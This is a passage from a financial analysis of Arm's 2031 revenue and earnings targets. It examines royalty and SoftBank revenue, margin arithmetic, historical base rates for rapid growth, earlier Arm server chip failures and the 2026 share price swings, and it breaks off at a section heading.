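In July, Child lowered his expectation for FY27 royalty growth from about 20% to the high teens. Royalties grew about 15% year over year in the first half, so Arm would need growth of roughly 20% in the second half to reach the high teens for the full year. The table shows how different FY27 results would affect the FY31 target of $6.5 billion.

| Royalty growth in FY27 | FY27 royalties | Growth a year then needed to reach $6.5 billion | FY31 royalties at 20% a year from FY28 |
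|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2.8 billion | 23.2% | $5.8 billion |
| 12% | $2.9 billion | 22.1% | $6.1 billion |
| 15% | $3.0 billion | 21.3% | $6.2 billion |
| 18% | $3.1 billion | 20.5% | $6.4 billion |

One slow year would make the target only a little harder to reach. If royalties grow only 8% in FY27, Arm would need growth of about 23% a year afterwards instead of 20%. Child said in July that he still expected growth of around 20% in FY28 and beyond, because phone makers were predicting a recovery.

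The IP business as a whole is roughly on schedule. Arm is on course for about $5.9 billion from royalties and licences in FY27. It would then need to grow about 14% a year to reach $10 billion, slightly less than the rate needed when Child made the forecast. Strong licence sales should also lead to royalties later.

Much of the royalty growth will have to come from data centers. Suppose they bring in $650 million of Arm's royalties in FY27 and everything else brings in $2.3 billion. If the rest grows 5% to 10% a year, data center royalties would have to reach $3.1 billion to $3.7 billion in FY31, which means growing about 50% a year for four years. They have been doubling every year, so this is possible. But the royalty forecast then depends on the same boom in server CPUs that Arm needs for its own chip. A slowdown in AI construction would reduce both royalties and chip sales, so investors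 can't assume that IP income would fully hold up if the chip business failed.

### What SoftBank pays

SoftBank is Arm's majority owner and one of its largest customers. It pays Arm for licences and for design services, which are work by Arm's engineers on SoftBank's chips. Dolphin Research puts these payments at $200 million in the December 2025 quarter, about 40% of that quarter's licence revenue. They were $193 million in the June 2026 quarter, and Child expected about $200 million in each of the following three quarters. At that rate, SoftBank would pay Arm almost $800 million in FY27, about 13% of Arm's total revenue and more than a quarter of its licence revenue.

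Child told investors in March that he expected revenue from SoftBank to grow by a high single-digit percentage each year. At 8% annual growth, that revenue would reach about $1.1 billion in FY31, almost a third of the $3.5 billion needed from licences and other fees.

An investor at Arm's Tokyo briefing had assumed that SoftBank's licence payments would stop growing once a project was finished, leaving only royalties. Thornton answered that chip companies usually build a series of chips and need new technology for each one. He said Arm could see SoftBank's plans and expected the payments to grow for several years, though it could see less further out. SoftBank clearly has a use for Arm's help, since it owns Ampere and the AI chip company Graphcore, and the two had about 1,500 engineers between them. But Thornton wouldn't say what those engineers were working on, and outsiders can't judge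 whether SoftBank will still need so much help in 2031 without knowing what it plans to sell.

SoftBank's payments are weaker evidence of what the market will pay for Arm's technology than an unrelated customer's would be, because SoftBank also gains as a shareholder when Arm's revenue rises. An unrelated customer that pays Arm $800 million a year has decided that the technology is worth the price. If SoftBank paid about $200 million in the September quarter, as Child expected, its payments were roughly the same as in December 2025, and the recent jump in licence revenue came from other customers.

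### From revenue to profit

In Child's example of a $1,000 chip, Arm's gross profit is about $50 for a CPU design, $100 for a compute subsystem and $500 for a finished chip. Those figures are before operating costs, which are mostly engineers' pay and the computing they use to design and test chips. Arm forecasts an operating margin of more than 65% for the IP business in FY31 and more than 30% for chips. At those margins, its operating profit would be about $33 from the CPU design, $65 from the compute subsystem and $300 from the chip. Selling the chip is still much more profitable per unit, which is why Arm can accept losing some royalties to its own product.

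The first AGI CPU won't earn that much. In July, Arm told analysts to expect a gross margin in the high 30s or low 40s, or about $400 on a $1,000 chip. The margin is lower partly because an outside chip design company did some of the work. Arm plans to bring more of that work in-house and raise the margin to 50% in a couple of years. Bringing the work in-house moves some of the cost from manufacturing to Arm's own engineering budget, so operating profit will probably improve less than gross profit.

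Early sales should help earnings even at a 40% gross margin. Thornton said in Tokyo that Arm's accounts already included almost all the costs of the chip business, so any gross profit would add to earnings per share. If Arm sells $1.9 billion of chips in FY28, a 40% margin would produce $760 million of gross profit, or roughly 60 cents a share after tax.

### Rebuilding the $9 a share

Arm's forecast margins for FY31 are enough to reconstruct its earnings target. Child described most of them as "over" or "at least" a certain figure, so the table uses the lowest margins that fit his forecast.

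| FY31, non-GAAP | IP business | Chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $15 billion | $25 billion |
| Gross profit | $9.9 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Operating costs | $3.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $6.4 billion |
| Operating profit | $6.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $11.0 billion |
| Earnings per share, rebuilt | $5.29 | $3.66 | $8.95 |
| Earnings per share, according to Arm | about $6 | about $3 | more than $9 |

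The table converts operating profit to earnings per share using Arm's results for the September 2026 quarter. Arm had a non-GAAP operating profit of $638 million and net income of $566 million that quarter, so tax, net of interest and other items, reduced profit by about 11%. Dividing $566 million by earnings of $0.52 a share gives about 1.09 billion shares. On that basis, each $1 billion of operating profit in FY31 adds about 81 cents to earnings per share.

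The result is very close to $9, so Arm's targets for revenue, margins and earnings are consistent with each other. Earnings would exceed $9 if margins were only slightly above Arm's minimum, and its cost forecast suggests that it expects them to be. Operating costs are on course for about $3.2 billion in FY27, and Child forecast growth in the mid-teens. At 15% a year, they would reach $5.6 billion in FY31, $0.8 billion less than in the table. Operating profit would then be $11.8 billion and earnings about $9.60 a share.

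Higher taxes or more shares could use up that margin for error. Arm pays its employees partly in shares, so the share count will probably rise. With a tax rate of 15% and 1.15 billion shares, an operating profit of $11 billion would give $8.13 a share, and $11.8 billion would give $8.72. Interest on the cash Arm builds up by FY31 would make up some of the difference.

Child claimed that revenue would grow more than 2.5 times faster than total costs. That works if he means operating costs, which would roughly double while revenue rises about fivefold. But operating costs exclude making the chips, on which Arm would spend about $7.5 billion in FY31. With that spending included, total costs would grow almost as fast as revenue. Arm's operating margin in FY31 would be about 44%, the same as in the September 2026 quarter.

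Arm's split between the two businesses is harder to reproduce. To earn $6 a share, the IP business would need an operating profit of about $7.4 billion, a margin of 74%. Chips would need only $3.7 billion to earn $3 a share, a margin of 25%, below the 30% that Child forecast. Thornton gave the split in round numbers, and he may have counted interest income or shared engineering costs differently. A higher tax rate and more shares would bring the chip figure closer to $3 but push the IP figure further below $6. In either version, the IP business earns more than half of the profit from 40% of the revenue.

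The 65% margin for the IP business also requires tight control of costs. It leaves $3.4 billion for operating costs in FY31, not much more than the $3.2 billion that the whole company, including chip development, is spending in FY27. Nearly all the growth in spending would therefore have to go to chips and new products. Thornton said most of it would go to new technology areas that Arm wasn't ready to discuss. He said any revenue from those areas would come on top of the forecast, and that margins could be higher if the investments failed. Margins would be higher in that case only if Arm then stopped spending on them.

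### What the $9 leaves out

Arm's earnings under standard accounting rules (GAAP) are much lower than its non-GAAP earnings. In the September 2026 quarter, GAAP earnings were $0.12 a share, compared with $0.52 on a non-GAAP basis.

| September 2026 quarter | Standard rules | Non-GAAP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $857 million | $547 million | $310 million |
| Operating profit | $201 million | $638 million | $437 million |
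| Net income | $130 million | $566 million | $436 million |
| Earnings per share | $0.12 | $0.52 | $0.40 |

Most of the difference is in research and development, because Arm pays its engineers partly in shares. Arm doesn't spend cash when it issues those shares, but they are still a cost to its owners, because each new share leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Without the shares, Arm would also have to pay its engineers more in cash.

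Net income under standard accounting rules also fell 45% from a year earlier, mainly because the 2025 quarter included income from the sale of Arm's Artisan business. Quartr's *Arm (ARM) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2025) puts that income at $131 million. Without it, profit in the 2025 quarter would have been about $107 million before any tax adjustment, so the $130 million in 2026 would have been an increase.

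Arm hasn't given an FY31 earnings target under standard rules, but the current difference allows a rough estimate. The costs that Arm leaves out are $437 million a quarter, or about $1.75 billion a year. If they grew 15% a year, like Arm's other operating costs, they would reach about $3.1 billion in FY31, or $2.80 a share. Earnings of $8.95 would then be about $6.15 under standard rules. The difference would be larger in dollars than it is now but much smaller relative to profit, if Arm's revenue grows as planned.

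### If chips or margins fall short

Arm's earnings per share would fall well short of $9 if it missed its chip target, but the size of the shortfall would depend on whether it could cut costs. Designing a server chip costs about the same whether Arm sells one million or five million. The table uses the same tax rate and share count as before, and keeps operating costs at $6.4 billion except where noted.

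| FY31 case | Operating profit | Non-GAAP earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| Arm's revenue targets and minimum margins | $11.0 billion | $8.95 |
| Chip gross margin of 40% | $9.5 billion | $7.73 |
| $5 billion of chips, with chip operating costs cut by two thirds | $8.0 billion | $6.51 |
| $5 billion of chips, with no cost cuts | $6.0 billion | $4.88 |
| $5 billion of chips at a 40% gross margin, with no cost cuts | $5.5 billion | $4.48 |
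| Royalties growing 14% a year instead of 20% | $9.5 billion | $7.76 |

With only $5 billion of chip sales and no cost cuts, the chip business would lose about $500 million, because its gross profit of $2.5 billion wouldn't cover $3 billion of operating costs. Arm would probably cut some spending first, so earnings of $5 to $6.50 a share seem more likely in this case. That would still be more than twice the roughly $2 a share Arm is on course to earn in FY27, but almost all of the increase would come from the IP business.

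A gross margin of 40%, which Arm expects for the first chip, would reduce earnings less than a shortfall in sales would. If the margin stayed at that level, chips would still add $3 billion of operating profit at full volume, and total earnings would fall by about $1.20 a share.

Losing royalties would reduce Arm's profit more than losing the same amount of chip sales. Losing $1 billion of IP revenue would cost about 81 cents a share, because Arm would save almost nothing by not delivering a design it has already made. Losing $1 billion of chip sales would cost about 41 cents, because Arm wouldn't have to pay to make the chips unless it had already ordered them. If SoftBank stopped paying for licences and design services, Arm could lose up to 87 cents a share, about the same as losing $2 billion of chip sales. The loss would be smaller if Arm moved the engineers to other work.

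## How often companies and server chips have grown this fast

Arm's revenue has to grow about 38% a year to rise from $4.92 billion in FY26 to $25 billion in FY31. Very few companies of Arm's size have grown that fast for five years.

A forecast based on Arm's own market, customers and chip supply takes what *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016, Credit Suisse) calls the inside view. The book recommends first finding the base rate, which is how often similar companies achieved the same thing, and then adjusting for what is special about the case. People who know a case well tend to be too optimistic about it. In one experiment the book describes, private equity investors expected a return of almost 30% on a current deal but reported only about 20% for similar past deals. When given the chance to revise, more than 80% of those who had rated the current deal higher lowered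 their forecast.

### Companies of Arm's size

*The Base Rate Book* covers the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value since 1950, including many that no longer exist. It sorts them by starting sales in 2015 dollars and measures growth after inflation. Arm's FY26 revenue is roughly $3.6 billion in 2015 dollars. If inflation is 2.5% a year, Arm needs real growth of 35% a year to meet its target.

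The group with sales of $3 billion to $4.5 billion contains 4,599 five-year periods. Sales grew by at least 35% a year in 27 of them, or about one in 170. In the next group up, with sales of $4.5 billion to $7 billion, sales grew that fast in 36 of 4,799 periods, or about one in 133. The table applies the first group's record to Arm's full target and to some lower totals.

| Arm's revenue in FY31 | Growth a year | After 2.5% inflation | Share of past cases that grew at least as fast |
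|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15% | 12% | between 10% and 23% |
| $15 billion | 25% | 22% | between 2.5% and 5% |
| $20 billion | 32% | 29% | between 1% and 2.5% |
| $25 billion | 38% | 35% | 0.6% |

The first row shows what Arm would earn if the IP business met its target and the chips sold nothing. That would be a good result for a company of this size, but not a rare one.

Among companies with sales below $325 million, 12% grew by 35% a year or more, compared with 0.2% of those with sales above $25 billion. A small company can grow that fast with one successful product, while Arm has to add $20 billion of yearly sales.

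The 0.6% figure probably overstates Arm's chances a little. The sample leaves out companies that disappeared within the five years, and it includes growth from mergers, while Arm's forecast relies on its own products. The periods also overlap, so a company that grew quickly for six or seven years can appear several times, and the 27 cases come from fewer than 27 companies.

An older study that used a different method reached a similar result. *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) measured the growth of American companies from 1951 to 1998. To be in the top 2% over five years, a company needed average sales growth of 40.5% a year. Among large companies, which clearly include Arm, the threshold was 27.9%. These figures are for sales per share and assume that shareholders reinvested their dividends, which adds a couple of percentage points a year for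 a typical company. Arm pays no dividend, so its 38% is even more unusual than the comparison suggests.

Past sales growth only weakly predicts future sales growth. Chan and colleagues found that 6.3% of companies had above-median sales growth five years in a row, twice as many as chance would produce. Among technology companies, 8.5% did. Across all companies, profit growth was no more persistent than chance would produce. Mauboussin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.19 between a company's sales growth in one five-year period and the next, so on average less than a fifth of any unusually fast growth carries over. Arm's revenue grew about 22% a year from FY23 to FY26. A forecaster who knew only that and Arm's size would predict growth of about 11% a year through FY31, when revenue would be a little over $8 billion.

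Base rates can also mislead. *The Base Rate Book* uses Tesla as its example because Elon Musk said in 2015 that he hoped to grow sales by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion, which no company of that size had ever done. Tesla's sales then rose from $4.0 billion in 2015 to $31.5 billion in 2020, or 51% a year, helped slightly by its purchase of SolarCity. Growth later slowed, and sales in 2025 were about $95 billion, compared with the almost $350 billion implied by the growth Musk had hoped for. Someone who used the base rate to rule out 50% annual growth would have been right about the full decade but badly wrong about the first five years.

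### Newer figures that include AI companies

Two of the same analysts, now at Morgan Stanley, updated the numbers in May 2026 in *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026). The paper covers 19,264 five-year periods for American companies that started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2025 dollars. Average growth, including inflation, was 6.9% a year, with a standard deviation of 11.1 percentage points. Arm's target is 2.8 standard deviations above that average. If growth followed a bell curve, about one company in 440 would do as well. The true odds are better because extreme growth is more common than it would be under a bell curve.

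Technology companies alone had lower average growth, at 6.1%, but their results varied more. Arm's target is still 2.4 standard deviations above their average.

Arm's forecast of 38% annual growth has precedents and is lower than the forecasts of some AI companies. Mauboussin and Callahan report that OpenAI expected sales to rise from $13.1 billion in 2025 to $284 billion in 2030, or 85% a year. No American public company has grown that fast from that size since 1950. In an earlier report, *Bayes and Base Rates* (2026), they said the same of Oracle's forecast that its cloud business would grow 75% a year.

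The chip business on its own has far fewer precedents. Under Arm's March plan, its revenue would grow from about $0.9 billion in FY28 to $15 billion three years later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found four American companies in the past fifty years that had gone from less than $1 billion to more than $10 billion in three years without relying on mergers: Moderna, Cheniere Energy, Uber and Google. The search relied heavily on AI models with some manual checks, so it may have missed a few. New products inside existing companies grow this fast more often than whole companies do. Gilead's sales, for example, rose from $11 billion to $25 billion in a year thanks to a hepatitis C drug, then leveled off and fell.

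### Three chip businesses that grew quickly

The closest successful examples are Nvidia's data center business, Broadcom's AI chips and AMD's server processors. The table shows their reported revenue in billions of dollars. Nvidia's fiscal years end in the following January, and Broadcom's end around the start of November.

| Year | Nvidia, data center | Broadcom, AI chips | AMD, data center |
|---|---|---|---|
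| 2017 | 1.9 | | |
| 2018 | 2.9 | | |
| 2019 | 3.0 | | |
| 2020 | 6.7 | | 1.7 |
| 2021 | 10.6 | | 3.7 |
| 2022 | 15.0 | | 6.0 |
| 2023 | 47.5 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | 115.2 | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| 2025 | 194 | 20 | 16.6 |

Nvidia's annual data center revenue took five years to grow from $1.9 billion to $15 billion, helped by the 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. Arm hopes to achieve the same increase in three years. During the AI boom, however, Nvidia's data center revenue more than tripled in the following year, and Broadcom's AI revenue rose from $3.8 billion to $20 billion in two years. Both grew faster than Arm needs to, and from larger starting points.

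Nvidia and Broadcom weren't selling ordinary processors, though. Nvidia's accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and customers had written much of their software for them, so rivals found it hard to compete even when Nvidia couldn't meet demand. Broadcom's AI revenue comes from networking chips and from accelerators it develops with a few very large customers, especially Google. A customer that has spent years on a custom chip can't easily switch suppliers. Buyers of AGI CPUs can switch more easily, because the same software runs on Nvidia's Vera with little change.

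AMD is the best comparison because it also sold server CPUs against an entrenched competitor. It had almost none of the market when it launched its EPYC line in 2017. Mercury Research, which tracks processor sales, estimates that AMD's unit share of server CPUs was about 3% at the end of 2018 and just under 11% at the end of 2021. AMD's data center revenue in 2024 included more than $5 billion from GPUs, which leaves at most about $7.6 billion for server CPUs and everything else. Seven years after launch, AMD was therefore selling at most about half as much as Arm hopes to sell roughly four years after the AGI CPU's first production deliveries.

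AMD also started with advantages that Arm lacks. EPYC ran existing x86 software, AMD had sold server chips before, and its main competitor, Intel, was struggling with manufacturing. But the market was growing slowly, so AMD had to take almost every sale from Intel. If the market quadruples, Arm can find buyers without displacing competitors' existing servers. AMD's recent sales suggest that market growth can matter more than anything a newcomer does.

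All three businesses are on the list because they succeeded, so a fair comparison also has to include the companies that tried to sell Arm-based server chips and failed.

### Why earlier Arm server chips failed

Calxeda, a Texas startup, was one of the first companies to make Arm server chips. It raised about $100 million and began selling a very low-power chip around 2012. The chip was a 32-bit design that could use only 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for many server programs, and most server software didn't yet run on Arm. Calxeda ran out of money at the end of 2013, before it could release a 64-bit successor.

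Applied Micro's X-Gene supported 64-bit software but arrived late and was slow. The first version used a 40-nanometer process when Intel was already at 22 nanometers, so Intel could fit far more circuitry in the same space and run it on less power. Cavium's first ThunderX, announced in 2014, had 48 cores, but each was weak, and many programs depend on the speed of a single core. Customers would have had to rewrite their software for a chip that was often no better than the one they had.

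Later chips were much better, but their owners still gave up on them. Qualcomm launched the 48-core Centriq in November 2017 at a list price of $1,995, close to what Arm has suggested for the AGI CPU. Cloudflare, now an AGI CPU customer, tested the Centriq and publicly praised its efficiency. Within about a year, Qualcomm had largely dismantled its server unit while cutting costs after Broadcom's failed bid for the company. Cavium's ThunderX2 could compete with Intel's chips and was used in a supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. Marvell bought Cavium in 2018 and decided two years later to design custom chips for large cloud companies instead of selling the next ThunderX as a standard product.

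Ampere, which grew out of Applied Micro's server team, got furthest, selling chips to Oracle, Microsoft and Google for their clouds. Microsoft and Google then announced their own Arm-based CPUs, Cobalt in 2023 and Axion in 2024. Ampere's sales fell from about $150 million in 2022 to less than $20 million in 2024, according to figures SoftBank published when it agreed to buy the company.

Several of these problems have gone, most clearly the software one. Arm (2026) says that Anthropic runs AI workloads on tens of millions of cores in Amazon's Arm-based Graviton chips, and that SAP is moving its core database and business software to Arm. Ordinary companies with old programs still have the software problem. Intel's manufacturing lead has gone too, since TSMC will make Arm's chips on a very advanced process. But AMD also uses TSMC, and its sixth-generation EPYC is on a newer process than the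 AGI CPU, so manufacturing gives Arm no advantage over AMD.

Money is less of a problem for Arm than it was for Calxeda, because Arm's IP business can pay for several generations of chips. It is less certain that Arm would keep paying. Qualcomm was also rich, and it abandoned a promising chip when its shareholders wanted savings. Arm has promised two more generations, so quitting would be more embarrassing, but it could still happen.

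Arm could still lose customers the way Ampere did. Ampere had a good chip, working software and three of the customers it needed, but it lost most of its business when two of them learned to design their own CPUs. Arm's forecast leaves out Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it relies on Meta and OpenAI, which could do the same.

Five attempts are too few for a reliable base rate. For events that have never happened, Mauboussin and Callahan mention a rule of thumb of dividing one by the number of attempts plus two. That gives a one in seven chance of building a lasting business of any size. The AGI CPU's chance of doing so is surely higher because it starts with better conditions than any of the five, but none of them came anywhere near $15 billion.

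### Arm's own forecasting record

At the end of Arm's investor session in March, Haas said the company had last given investors such projections around its flotation in September 2023, and "we beat all of that as we stand here today".

He was broadly right about revenue. Bloomberg's *Arm Sees Sales Growth of More Than 20% Next Year* (2023) reported that Arm had told investors to expect growth of 11% in FY24 and in the mid-20% range in FY25. Wang and Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters at the time that FY23 revenue was $2.68 billion. Revenue then grew 21% to $3.23 billion in FY24 and 24% to $4.01 billion in FY25. Arm easily beat the first forecast and roughly met the second, so FY25 revenue was about 8% higher than the two forecasts implied.

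Part of the growth came from price increases, which Haas told investors had given Arm a "larger bump than seen historically" (Fortune, 2023). Arm could raise its prices because chip companies had few alternatives to its designs, whereas buyers of server CPUs have several.

A longer-term forecast from 2024 is a better test. In a question-and-answer session published by SoftBank (2024), Thornton said that royalties should grow by a high-teens percentage or 20% a year and licences by a mid-single-digit percentage, and agreed that this would hold for about ten years. Royalties have since grown as he predicted, by about 20% a year, from $1.80 billion in FY24 to $2.61 billion in FY26. The royalty part of Arm's FY31 target assumes the same 20% growth, so it extends the 2024 forecast.

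Licence revenue grew far faster than he predicted, from $1.43 billion to $2.31 billion in two years. Growth of 5% a year would have taken it to only $1.58 billion. Arm's forecasts were too low partly because SoftBank, its majority owner, became a much bigger customer. SoftBank's payments probably account for much of the extra $730 million.

This record is weak evidence that Arm's chip forecast will be accurate. Arm could predict royalties well because it had already signed the contracts and knew which products its customers were developing. A two-year forecast made before a company goes public also tends to be cautious, because missing it would be very damaging. For chips, Arm is forecasting five years ahead with no past sales to go by, and it depends on manufacturers it doesn't control.

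Arm's earlier predictions about servers are more relevant, and they were too optimistic about timing. In the mid-2010s, its executives spoke of taking a fifth or a quarter of the server market by 2020, but Arm-based chips had only a few percent that year. The largest cloud companies moved to Arm in the years that followed, and by now they have gone further than those executives had hoped. A similar delay of several years would leave Arm far short of its FY31 target.

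### How much the AI boom changes the odds

Old growth rates may well understate how fast an AI chip company can grow. FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026) put revenue growth at semiconductor companies in the S&P 500 at 52% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 11.4% for the whole index. In an industry growing that fast, 38% growth at one company isn't remarkable, though sustaining it for five years still would be.

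Mauboussin and Callahan weigh the argument that base rates no longer apply. In its favor, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, OpenAI's sales more than tripled in 2025, and companies whose main assets are ideas and software grow faster than others. They counter that the integrated circuit and the commercial internet also arrived during the 75 years the data cover, so the data already include any effect those inventions had on growth.

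About half of the 25 fastest five-year growth records in their sample date from the 1990s, the decade of the internet boom. That is more than three times as many as if they were spread evenly over the seven decades. Average growth after inflation was also higher, at 4.9%, and results varied more. If growth rates followed a bell curve, those two differences would make 35% real growth about five times as likely as in the full sample, which would raise Arm's 0.6% to 2% or 3%. Most of the fastest growers relied on mergers, so the boom may have had a smaller effect on companies that grew without them. But companies are investing more in AI than they did in the internet, according to Mauboussin and Callahan, which could make this boom's effect larger.

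They recommend revising a base rate in proportion to the strength of the evidence. If a piece of evidence is ten times as likely to appear for a company that will grow this fast as for one that won't, it raises a 0.6% chance to about 6%. Reaching even odds would take evidence that favors success by about 170 to one. Arm's $2 billion of demand, AMD's booming server sales and the high market forecasts all count in Arm's favor, but they mostly reflect the same AI spending, so treating them as independent would overstate Arm's chances.

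Markets rarely quadruple in five years, so most companies in the historical sample would have had to take a lot of business from competitors to grow by 38% a year. If the server CPU market reaches $100 billion, however, any company that keeps its share will grow by 33% a year. The unusual part of Arm's target would then be raising its share from nothing to 15% in about four years. AMD took slightly longer to reach 11% of units, even though its customers' software posed fewer obstacles.

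The boom could also end before FY31. The telecom companies that laid cable in the late 1990s rightly expected more internet traffic, but they built too much too soon and many went bankrupt. Even without a crash, data centers may open late, which would delay their CPU purchases by just as long. Mauboussin and Callahan cite a database of 16,000 large projects, collected by the economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg, in which only 8.5% finished both on time and on budget.

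Given all this, the AI boom could justify raising the estimated chance of reaching $25 billion from 0.6% to perhaps 5% to 10%. A higher estimate would need evidence about the AGI CPU itself, such as repeat orders from customers who could have bought something else.

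## What the share price jump implied and what became of it

Arm's shares closed at $157.07 on 25 March 2026, up 16.4% from $134.96 the day before. The gain of $22.11 a share added about $23 billion to the company's market value. The shares had lost almost all of that gain by 30 March. The price then climbed above $450 in June and fell to $152.20 on 20 November, while Arm's FY31 targets stayed the same.

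### Why reports of the jump differ

Figures for the jump in news reports ranged from 6.5% to 20%, mostly because reporters checked the price at different times. The opening, high and closing prices below come from Stoculator's *Arm Holdings plc American Depositary Shares (ARM) NASDAQ* (2026), a record of daily prices.

| Time | Price | Change from the 24 March close |
|---|---|---|
| Close, 24 March | $134.96 | |
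| After-hours trading, 24 March | about $144 | +6.5% |
| Before the opening, 25 March | about $153 | about +13% |
| Opening, 25 March | $148.26 | +9.9% |
| Morning, 25 March | $162.10 | +20.1% |
| High, 25 March | $166.69 | +23.5% |
| Close, 25 March | $157.07 | +16.4% |

Arm's shares fell 1.4% in regular trading on 24 March. Cherney reported that evening that they jumped in after-hours trading once Arm had issued its financial projections. The 20% figure comes from *Arm shares rally as new AI chip to drive billions*, Ajmera's Reuters report from the next morning, when the gain in market value was on track to exceed $29 billion. About a fifth of that gain had disappeared by the close.

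Intel and AMD each rose more than 5% that morning. Ajmera attributed their gains to Arm's forecast, which suggested a larger market for every maker of server CPUs.

Investors traded 29 million Arm shares on 25 March, nearly three times as many as the day before. That was less than 3% of the company's roughly 1.06 billion shares, most of which SoftBank holds. The $23 billion gain therefore comes from applying the price set in those trades to all of Arm's shares.

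### How a forecast for 2031 moves a price in 2026

Investors often value a company by multiplying its yearly earnings per share by a price-to-earnings multiple, which is higher for companies whose profits they expect to grow quickly. Ajmera reported that Arm was trading at 63 times the earnings analysts expected over the next twelve months, compared with 27 for AMD. Arm's multiple will probably be lower in 2031, because a company that has already grown fivefold usually has less growth ahead of it.

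Arm expects chips to contribute about $3 of its FY31 earnings target of more than $9 a share. At 30 times earnings, that $3 would add $90 to the share price in March 2031. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year would discount that $90 to $51 in March 2026, because $51 growing at 12% a year becomes $90 after five years.

The investor would pay less than $51 if the chips might fail. Suppose Arm will earn either the full $3 or nothing from them:

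Gain today = probability × earnings per share × multiple ÷ (1 + yearly return)⁵

With a gain of $22.11, the probability is 43%. The table shows the result for other multiples and required returns.

| Yearly return investors want | 20 times earnings | 30 times earnings | 40 times earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 40% | 30% |
| 12% | 65% | 43% | 32% |
| 15% | 74% | 49% | 37% |

The full share price helps narrow this down. At 30 times earnings and a 12% return, even the full $9 would be worth only $153 in March 2026, less than investors paid on 25 March. They were evidently assuming a higher multiple, a lower return or larger profits. At 40 times earnings and the same return, the $6 that Arm expects from its IP business would be worth $136, almost exactly the price before the announcement. A figure of about one third for the chips therefore fits the full price better than 43% does.

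A higher required return could also be justified, because Arm's shares are unusually volatile. Moadel (2026), in *Arm Just Dropped 21% in a Month*, gives them a beta of 3.9, which means they have tended to move almost four times as much as the market. Investors usually want to be compensated for that kind of risk.

The all-or-nothing assumption is unrealistic, since Arm could easily sell a third or half as many chips as it hopes. The percentages are better read as the average chip profit investors expected, as a share of Arm's target. A figure of 32% could mean that investors saw a 32% chance of Arm earning $3 a share from the chip, or that they were sure it would earn about $1.

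### What else was in the $22

Investors already knew that Arm was working on its own chip. Cherney reported that the company had signaled this in 2025. Arm's shares rose 18% between 13 and 23 March, perhaps partly because some buyers expected good news. The $22 rise therefore measures only the change in what investors expected. If the price on 24 March already included $10 a share for the chip business, that business was worth $32 a share a day later. At 30 times earnings and a 12% return, this would raise the implied probability from 43% to 63%.

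Other parts of the announcement have the opposite effect. For example, Arm also forecast that its IP business would double. If $5 of the gain came from that forecast, the same calculation gives 34% for the chips.

Adjusting for the rise in the whole sector is harder. Subtracting 5 percentage points from Arm's gain, to match the rise in Intel and AMD, would leave about $15 a share and an implied probability of 30%. But if Arm's own forecast caused the sector to rise, this adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to measure. It would make more sense for separating Arm's expected share of the market from the market's size.

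*Arm Holdings Stock Jumps 16% On New In-House Chip For AI* (Raghunath, 2026) reports that the investment bank Raymond James upgraded the shares on the same day. The upgrade was a response to the announcement, so their effects on the share price cannot be cleanly separated.

The implied probability also depends heavily on when the price rise is measured. With a multiple of 30 and a 12% return, the opening price on 25 March gives a probability of 26%, and the day's high gives 62%. On 30 March, three trading days after the jump, the shares closed at $136.96, only $2 above their price before it, which gives 4%. They rose 10% the next day. An estimate that changes this much in a week can't be a precise measure of confidence in a chip that won't bring in much revenue until FY28.

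### The rise to $452

The shares rose back above their 25 March close in mid-April and kept climbing, at first mainly because of news about other companies. On 24 April they rose 14.8% to $234.81. Yahoo Finance's *Arm Holdings (ARM) Soars to All-Time High on Strong CPU Demand* attributed the rise to Intel's strong results, which had made the brokerage D.A. Davidson more optimistic about CPUs. Intel's sales are relevant to Arm's market forecast, but they don't show whether anyone will buy the AGI CPU.

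Arm's shares fell after its May results, which directly affected the chip forecast. The shares had risen 13.6% on 6 May, before the results came out that evening. Arm then reported that demand for its chip had doubled to more than $2 billion, but royalties were $671 million, below the $690 million analysts had expected, according to SiliconANGLE. The next day the shares lost 10.1%, or $24 each, despite the doubled demand. That was more than they had gained on 25 March, but it mostly reversed the previous day's rise, so the $19 million royalty shortfall doesn't by itself explain the $25 billion drop in Arm's value.

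The price rose fastest between 15 May and 1 June, when it almost doubled in ten trading days, from $209.16 to $408.85. On 1 June it rose 15.7%. Insider Monkey's *Arm Holdings (ARM) Notches All-Time High as Nvidia Showcases New Tech* attributed the rise to Nvidia's launch of new chips that use Arm's architecture and to favorable notes from two analysts. Arm would earn royalties on Nvidia's chips, but they would not add to AGI CPU sales.

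Haas's suggestion that Arm might reach $15 billion early came at about the same time. Parameter (2026) linked it to a new high of $427.99 on 2 June, though the shares closed down that day. Wittenstein (2026), in *Arm's US$218 bil leap makes it one of market's priciest stocks*, attributed the year's rise, which had reached 277% by 4 June, mainly to Arm's plans to make its own chips. Those plans probably played a large part, but so many favorable reports about CPUs came out in those weeks that nobody can say how large.

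Arm's share price most likely peaked on 18 June. *Arm Stock Is Up 235% in 2026* (Moadel, 2026) gives a high of $444.80 on 17 June. *ARM Holdings* (ProfitBridge, 2026) gives a record close of $439.46 on 18 June and a 52-week high, by then, of $452.61. Later reports give $452.70, and the nine-cent difference probably comes from their data suppliers.

At the record close, Arm was worth about $466 billion, a price that meeting its own targets could no longer justify. An investor who bought at $439.46 and wanted 12% a year would have needed the shares to trade at 84 times earnings in March 2031, even if Arm earned the full $9 a share. If the shares traded at 40 times earnings instead, Arm would have to earn about $19 a share. If $6 of that came from the IP business, chips would have to earn $13, more than four times Arm's target. Some buyers may have expected much larger chip sales or further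 products, and Parameter mentions speculation that Arm would also make a custom AI accelerator. Others may have bought just because the price was rising.

### The fall from June to October

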